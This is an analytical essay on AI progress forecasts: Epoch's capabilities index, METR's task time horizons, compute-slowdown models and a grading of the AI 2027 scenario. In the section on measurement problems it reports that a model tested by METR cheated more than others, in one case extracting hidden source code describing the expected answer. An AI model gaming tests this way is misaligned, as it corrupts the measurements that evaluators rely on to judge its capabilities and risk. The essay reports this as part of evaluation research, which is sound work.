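GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of the trend for models without reasoning training. It looked weak because o1, which had reasoning training and was released ten weeks earlier, scored five points higher. Pretraining was still working about as well as before, but developers had found that reasoning training worked better.

GPT-5 caused a louder argument. Gary Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that it showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collected the replies in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, chiefly that OpenAI hadn't scaled GPT-5 up. Marcus answered that it must be larger than GPT-4. Both sides were partly right. GPT-5 used about three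 times as much training compute as GPT-4, with a plausible range from about equal to ten times as much, according to data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Earlier generations had increased compute about a hundredfold, so GPT-5 couldn't show what another increase of that size would do.

Marcus's better argument was that a company with tens of billions of dollars had chosen not to build the bigger model. That choice is evidence that a bigger model would have been poor value compared with more reasoning training, not that progress had stopped. A line through the scores of the five reasoning models that set records before GPT-5 predicts a score of 150.5 for GPT-5, which scored 150.0.

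Public reactions were a poor guide to the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same as GPT-5, four points below the trend, but it changed many programmers' minds about AI agents. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had called agents "slop" in October 2025 and said they would take a decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) suggests that the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen low enough for people to hand over whole projects. That can happen without any change in the trend, as the earlier example of a 100-step task showed.

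### Whether progress really sped up

Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best models without reasoning training. The first reasoning models also started almost five points higher, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends once. The bent line fit better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, enough to raise someone's confidence in a bend from 50% to 85%. Progress after the bend was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast. But the likely dates for the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. This is probably because the method required the two lines to meet, so if scores jumped in September 2024, it would have to place the bend too early.

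Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that requirement and looked at four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. It hadn't on the fourth, WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no other tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The acceleration is probably real in those subjects, but these data provide little evidence about work that is harder to check.

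The faster rise also may not last. Matheus Popst, commenting on a forecast of AI progress, suggests that companies were rapidly scaling up expensive methods from almost nothing. A rough calculation supports him. Fogelson and colleagues note that this kind of index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If effective compute was growing 12-fold a year when the index rose 6 points a year, a rise of 14 points a year would correspond to growth of about 330-fold. No company increased its total compute that fast, but reinforcement-learning compute could grow at that rate for a while because it was so small. In OpenAI's charts, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised scores on a mathematics contest from about 26% to 88%.

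Reinforcement learning no longer uses a small share of training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total. If Popst is right and nothing new replaces reinforcement learning, the index should return towards its old slope. It hadn't by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line. No other model beat Fable 5 by the end of August, but the data stop before GPT-6, and a gap of under three months is too short to mean much.

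Popst also points out that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. It therefore can't be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development.

### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at first looked like a sign of acceleration. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the document Anthropic published with the model, explains how the company tests for acceleration. Anthropic picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

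Earlier Claude models had followed a steady trend for two years. According to Wiblin, Mythos then brought roughly six months of progress in three months. If AI progress in general had doubled in speed, AGI would arrive much sooner than the old trend implied.

Two months later Anthropic released an improved version as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the gain over the preview was about what the old rate would have produced. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos heavily in their research during those months, so progress should have stayed fast if the model's help had caused the jump. Wiblin prefers the simpler explanation that Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models. On this view, a company gets a jump each time it trains a new largest model and then returns to its usual rate. He stresses that this rests on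 two releases only two months apart.

The jump also appears, from Epoch AI's public data, to have been partly Anthropic catching up. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April 2026, four points below the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 a week later. When Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, Anthropic had made more than five months' normal progress in under two months, but the field as a whole was still almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI has no score for the April preview, which may have been somewhat above the trend.

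If the explanation is right, Mythos supports the original scaling argument. Many people had concluded from GPT-4.5 that larger pretrained models were no longer worth building, but a year later a larger pretrained model led the field. Anthropic may also have improved the training that follows pretraining, however, so the model's lead may not be due to size alone.

### The bear case and the mathematics benchmark

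Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) was the most useful sceptical forecast of the period because it said what he expected from particular models and methods. He accepted that the scaling laws would hold, but thought they measured text prediction, not general intelligence. He expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable at fixed kinds of task, but to help little where answers are hard to check. He thought AGI would need a different approach, which he guessed was 5 to 15 years away.

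He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 gained 12.4 points over GPT-4.5, which had gained 11.4 over GPT-4. The later gain took five months, and the earlier one took nearly two years. He could fairly reply that he had meant a much larger pretrained model, and that he had said beforehand that benchmark jumps were meaningless, though the second reply makes his forecast hard to test with any benchmark.

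We may learn little about the larger disagreement from one benchmark, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, is an example. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of it, when earlier models could solve almost none. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He reports in his article for 80,000 Hours that models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra saturated even its hardest tier. His forecast was about four years too slow, though he doesn't say which tier it covered.

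Ruthenis, a sceptic about AGI, had mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. He was roughly nine months too early, and the more optimistic forecaster was much too late. The result shows that rapid progress in mathematics was compatible with both views, so Ruthenis's better forecast should not be counted as evidence for his scepticism.

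Ruthenis didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to AI solving mathematics as a field, and wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The field isn't finished, but this is close enough to that condition that the rest of his forecast deserves less confidence than he gave it. When he last reported his view, in a September 2025 comment on Mowshowitz's article, he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, but left about a 20% chance that they would transform the world anyway.

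His main claim, that the gains won't spread to work without checkable answers, is still unresolved. Todd notes that o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. But AI still did badly in 2026 when researchers asked it to run a shop.

### The cost of thinking for longer

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different worry, that much of the improvement came from spending more on inference and that this would become uneconomic. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone asks a question. If each advance needs several times more thinking, using an AI will eventually cost more than hiring a person, and the advance will be used only in demonstrations.

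In January 2026, Wiblin similarly suggested that longer thinking might explain more than half of the gains of 2025. By July he had largely withdrawn this because Redwood Research found that the cost of using AI to complete the tasks in METR's tests had stayed near 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer.

This is possible even though models now generate hundreds or thousands of times more text than they did several years ago, because most of the extra text goes into longer tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and AI costs 3% as much for the same work. A one-hour task then costs $3 of AI time and a 16-hour task costs $48, but the person's charge also rises 16-fold. Ord's worry would come true only if the percentage rose. Models also reason longer about the same task than they used to, but cheaper computing has offset some of that cost.

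The 3% figure implies some room for further gains, because a company could let a model think roughly 30 times longer and still pay no more than it would pay a person. This would raise performance once, after which progress would return to its earlier rate. Both people and models also get less from each extra hour on a problem. The extra thinking time could still matter for work where staff are very expensive, such as AI research.

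Redwood's finding comes from one benchmark, which consists mostly of well-specified programming tasks, and the percentage might be higher for messier work. The finding also doesn't cover the most striking results. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. No person had solved it, so there is no human cost to compare. For ordinary work, the evidence so far is against Ord's worry.

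### Whether a change of method still confirms the argument

Capability kept rising after 2024, but partly for different reasons from those most forecasts had relied on. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that believers in scaling should therefore lose some confidence. People rightly moved their AGI forecasts earlier when pretraining beat expectations, and if they refuse to move them later when it disappoints, they are counting only the evidence they like. The post acknowledges that models got much better and that scaling was essential, but the models also needed further training after pretraining, and the gains from that training may not grow as steadily with compute.

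We can check the forecast that larger pretrained models will keep getting smarter at the rate we have seen. It is much harder to disprove the claim that researchers will find some way to continue the trend, because any success confirms it and any pause may be temporary. We also can't use the old scaling law to predict how fast the new method will improve. A forecaster who extends 14 points a year to 2030 is extrapolating from the early years of reinforcement learning, when gains took little compute.

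The case for scaling is stronger than it may look, because its supporters had described the change of method before the slowdown. Patel's Believer described it in 2023, including the need for a model that succeeds occasionally, and Branwen had imagined something like it in 2020. Patel's Skeptic thought it would probably fail and that nothing else could fill the gap. The events of 2024 were therefore a real test of the broader argument that general methods improve as developers give them more compute, and the results supported it.

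Pretraining hasn't clearly failed. GPT-4.5 was slightly above its trend, and a larger pretrained model is the best explanation for Mythos. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects companies to train models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best models in use when it was written, probably between 2029 and 2031. That would be slightly more than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the author thinks it may not be enough for AGI.

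Todd goes further and argues that falling returns prompt researchers to look for something better, which is why a new source of progress appears as an old one weakens. He thinks this has happened every one or two years. That is plausible, but the record is short, and some of his examples overlap. For instance, reasoning training and longer thinking arrived together and depend on each other.

By a stricter count, two changes of method have kept the trend going since 2020: the new balance of model size and data in 2022, and reinforcement learning in 2024. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting from a short record, gives a 75% chance that the next change will succeed after two successes and no failures. If the trend needs two more changes to last until AGI, the rule gives about a 60% chance that both will succeed.

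## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Epoch AI's index tracks how fast models improve, but nobody can tell from a 14-point gain what new things a model can do. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo now leads, considers the trend in time horizons flawed but still the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

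### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR uses tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates of how long the task would take. It then runs an AI model on each task six to eight times and records each attempt as a success or a failure.

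The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. In a simpler form of the equation given by METR (2026), it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses h and β separately for each model.

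Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall 16-fold when the task gets 16 times longer, so β is 1. They reach 1 to 1 at four hours, so the model has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. If β were 0.5, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

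Two groups of tasks determine the curve exactly. METR uses more than 200 tasks, and no curve fits all the results, so it picks the values of h and β that make the whole set of successes and failures most probable.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The figure is also imprecise. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over 20. One of the measure's main creators wrote in METR's notes on its limitations (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

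### How the trend depends on the tasks

In the original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and the second by 8.

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling times changed as follows.

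| Models included | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old measurements for models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper because older models did worse on the new tasks and newer ones did better. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

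The choice of tasks therefore changed the measured speed of progress, even though the models were the same. The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A horizon of one month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, is almost exactly five doublings longer. At the three rates in the right-hand column, AI would reach a one-month horizon in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

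Kwa and colleagues originally forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects to treating that as a date for AGI. It argues that important new ideas take a person at least a month, and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, so the same trend points to human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040.

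The doubling time could also keep shrinking. An AI that could do anything a person can do would have an unlimited time horizon, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. But the data provide little evidence about when growth might speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one uncertain number that controls this acceleration can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

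METR argues that the trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so measuring one model's horizon wrongly by a factor of two would hardly change the long-run doubling time. I find this convincing for the seven-month figure, but less so for the recent acceleration, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. If METR's estimated times for the other 26 are too long or too short on average, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

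### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

Ryan Greenblatt extended the trend to the end of 2026 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, when GPT-5 held the record at about two and a quarter hours. He calculated that the best models would have a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. He argued from these figures that Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 needed progress much faster than the trend.

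The models reached that point about eight months early. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Blockchain News gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. By September, frontier models had passed 16 hours at 50% success and were at about 3 hours at 80%.

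Greenblatt correctly predicted that progress would continue, but he underestimated its speed. His forecast assumed the horizon would double every six or seven months, and from GPT-5 to Mythos it doubled roughly every four. This is strong evidence against the view, common after GPT-5, that progress had stalled. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2040, because people who expect either date could have expected AI to do 16-hour programming tasks in 2026.

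In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%, only partly because of METR's results. This was a modest revision, which multiplied the odds by a little over 2.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her own forecast in January 2026. Her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from a horizon of five hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then added a little because recent growth looked faster.

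She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance to her median in under two months. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. She calculated that, starting from five hours, the long-run trend would have given a forecast of 16 hours for the end of 2026, the trend since 2024 would have given 43, and the trend within 2025 would have given 54. She concluded that the most recent year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

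Her two forecasts are far enough apart that a reliable measurement of a horizon above 100 hours would be a good test between them, but METR has no tasks that can supply one. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to her January figures gives about a 1% chance of a horizon that long. In March she thought it more likely than not. Such a measurement would therefore favour her March forecast by a Bayes factor of at least 50, far more than the Olympiad medal could provide.

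### Why success made the measurements worse

METR can estimate precisely how long a task a model can complete only if the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others that are somewhat longer. If the model in the earlier example still succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at one-hour tasks but improved at the 16-hour ones until it rarely failed them, METR could no longer make a precise estimate.

| Successes in 10 attempts at 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
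|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1,250 hours |

Two extra successes raise the model's estimate from two days of work to more than seven months. The curve is now so flat that it crosses 50% success far beyond the longest task, at a point that depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR's newest results have this problem because its longest task takes less than 30 hours. David Rein of METR told Understanding AI that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy". Its 95% range ran from about 5 hours to 66.

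METR's estimates also depend on how it fits the curve and which tasks it uses. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. If METR had used only the tasks it keeps secret, the figure would have been about 7 hours. METR also tried counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve too flat. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

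Cheating made the next measurement almost useless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

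How accurate Cotra's forecasts look depends on which of these rules is used. A result of 11.3 hours is below most of what she expected in January, and 270 hours is well above the 100 she named in March. METR considers none of the figures reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a model's risk, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it isn't fresh evidence that the trend continued.

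METR is working on longer tasks, but Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful. Ten people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. But a team can split up a month-long software project, and teams nearly always split up projects that would take one person several years. If big projects are mostly collections of smaller ones, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete a project of any size by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of itself.

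Cotra doesn't expect dividing up long projects to work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggests measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two measures have been nearly the same for METR's tasks so far, but they would differ more for longer tasks. Going from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon might then be a much smaller step than it sounds.

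### Objections to the measure

METR tests AI on the kind of work AI does best. A program can score the tasks, so companies can train models on similar ones, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which OpenAI had said it was targeting. With so few tasks, one or two more successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

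METR has looked at other subjects and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. Those shorter horizons would reach today's software horizons in about two years if they doubled every four months, or in three to four years if they doubled every seven. But METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It hasn't shown that ability at such work grows as fast as ability at clean tasks, which is what sceptics mainly doubt.

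The length of task an AI can complete can vary widely even within programming. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. On such work an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. On typical tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's. By these estimates, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of four to six hours on typical company tasks and about 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked ones.

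Another objection is that the people METR pays to do the tasks, though skilled and with about five years' experience on average, have never seen the code before. METR agrees that its tasks are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would face. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. At that ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon could replace only about an hour of an experienced employee's work. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so correcting for it would make forecast dates only 13 months later at the recent rate, or 23 at the older one, provided that the advantage of experience stays the same as tasks get longer.

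The 50% success level is arbitrary. METR emphasises it because measurements are most precise in the middle of the curve, but few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, always switches METR's chart to 80%. A model that succeeds at each task half the time would complete a project of three consecutive tasks one time in eight. At 80% per task, it would complete the project about half the time.

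METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of success rate changes the level more than the trend. This is only partly independent evidence, because METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Some jobs need success rates above 98%, and METR can't measure horizons at those rates. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. In the worked example, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes, but that estimate is too far from the data to be reliable.

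A 50% horizon also doesn't show how many tasks a model never completes. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, sometimes succeeded at another third and never succeeded at the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better on the 19 tasks that Cotra counted as taking people more than eight hours, always succeeding at 4, sometimes at 10 and never at 5. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks a model will never complete still needs someone to check the work.

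These objections are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a one-month horizon could do a month of anyone's job. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI has improved quickly at programming, since most of them would have applied equally to the models of 2023.

### What slower growth in compute would do

The time horizon has grown alongside spending on compute, which may grow more slowly from about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, models how such a slowdown would affect the trend. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for those experiments limits their progress.

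Those assumptions lead to a simple rule. Let g be the yearly growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows r times as fast as compute, effective compute grows at a rate of g × (1 + r). If the horizon grows e times as fast as effective compute, then:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × g

The paper argues that e and r have been roughly constant, because both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. So if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. The paper estimates e at 0.454 and cites a figure of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With those numbers, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms stay the same, and by 7.7 once the extra experiments have produced better algorithms.

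To check the first part, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top. The researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't regard the result as decisive.

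They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the usual rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would reach that horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth must happen after the slowdown.

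If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two, because each further gain would need more compute than the last.

These dates already look too late. The paper started from a doubling time of seven months, but at the faster rate measured since 2023, AI would reach a one-month horizon in September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The acceleration is also hard to explain with the rule itself. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the horizon's growth rate rises by 75%. To explain that, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to elevenfold a year, and the estimates of compute growth show no increase close to that size. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning is a better explanation, so the rule may become more accurate again once that expansion slows.

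The assumption about experiments matters more for the long run. It rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without much more compute. When the paper adds human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But that calculation uses OpenAI's headcount, which grew 1.6-fold a year. A company that could run millions of capable AI researchers might increase its research labour much faster.

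A slowdown in compute growth would therefore help test two views of AI progress. If horizons slowed in proportion, compute was probably the main limit, but if they kept doubling every four months, AI was probably speeding up its own development, or people had found much better methods. To tell the difference, METR would need tasks that take people hundreds of hours.

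## Two forecasts for 2027, from the AI 2027 scenario and from Anthropic

AI that speeds up its own development would steepen nearly every trend described so far, and two well-known forecasts for 2027 depend on that speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote in a blog post about its policy recommendations to the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. *AI 2027* included numbers for 2025 and 2026. Ryan Greenblatt worked out the numbers that Anthropic's forecast would require for those years, since Anthropic hadn't given any.

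### The scenario and its authors

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier work. In 2021 he wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the forecast could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the period. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in 2024. His co-authors on *AI 2027* included Eli Lifland, who ranks first in RAND's forecasting programme, and Scott Alexander.

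The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. Most of 2025 and 2026 looks fairly ordinary, with impressive but unreliable agents, wider use of coding tools, and rising revenue. By the end of 2026, AI has made software research 1.9 times as fast. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", better than its best programmers, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

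In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario was meant to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Every added detail makes the whole less likely, but a vague story is hard to check. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. Nobody should have expected the whole story to come true, so it makes more sense to grade its parts.

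Most of the predictions for 2025 extend existing trends, while those for 2027 assume that AI will speed up AI research. According to a note from Alexander's blog, reprinted in the wiki entry *AI 2027*, the accuracy of the August 2025 predictions, which came true only weeks late, was therefore little evidence for the predictions about self-improvement.

### How the 2025 predictions did

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, a measure expected to rise by 10 points rises by 6.5.

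| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% comes from averaging the grades within each category and then averaging across categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they are less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much of it companies will have. That's reasonable, but even if every measurement is right, the true pace could be anywhere from about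 60% to 85%.

One grade depends on which curve counts as AI 2027's prediction. A published graph of its time horizon forecast contained an error. AI's time horizon at 80% success grew at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the actual model.

However, the model's curve gets much steeper in 2026. It reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, while the best models METR had measured were at about 3 hours in September. A 40-fold rise in the remaining months would be far faster than anything METR has recorded. The forecast looked accurate at the end of 2025 but will therefore probably look poor a year later, although METR's tests become less reliable on tasks that long.

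Revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the forecast. AI 2027 projected that the leading company's revenue would reach an annual rate of $55 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion already amounts to about $67 billion a year.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for that they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

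### Newman's objection about uplift

Steve Newman, whose indicators appeared earlier, objected on his blog, Second Thoughts, that the average made the most important number easy to miss. Uplift causes nearly everything that happens in the scenario in 2027, and the authors had given it a pace of only 17%. Newman took this to mean that uplift itself was 17% of what they had predicted, until Lifland corrected him.

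Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low grade comes mostly from a mistaken estimate of the starting level of uplift. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. After seeing the trial, they lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

Some invented numbers show why this matters so much. Suppose the forecast put uplift at 1.30 at the start and 1.48 a year later. If uplift really started at 1.15 and rose to 1.33, it grew by the predicted 0.18. But measured from the assumed 1.30, it gained only 0.03, or 17% of the predicted growth.

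The reply is a good answer to the charge that uplift is hardly growing, but the lower level of uplift still delays the scenario. OpenBrain's research takes off when uplift gets high enough, however fast it has been rising. In the example, AI's real contribution at the start was 0.15, half of the 0.30 the authors had assumed. Kokotajlo now estimates that this contribution doubles every five months, so starting with half as much would delay the scenario by five months, much less than a pace of 17% suggests.

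Newman accepted that revenue deserves a lot of weight. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $60 billion a year, which he called crazy high for such a young technology. But he also thought it was low for models with such good benchmark scores, because companies would probably pay far more for AI that could do everything those scores imply.

### How the authors' own forecasts moved

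The AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly weaker milestone than the scenario's superhuman coder. The forecasts got later during 2025, and at the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April the medians moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they moved slightly earlier again.

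The AI Futures Project lists several reasons for the April change. METR's new tasks showed a steeper trend, newer models had continued it, and both men lowered their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so with his estimated doubling time of four months, this judgement alone brought the date forward by about six months.

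By August the authors wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead propose extending the trend in uplift instead:

months to an automated coder = D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

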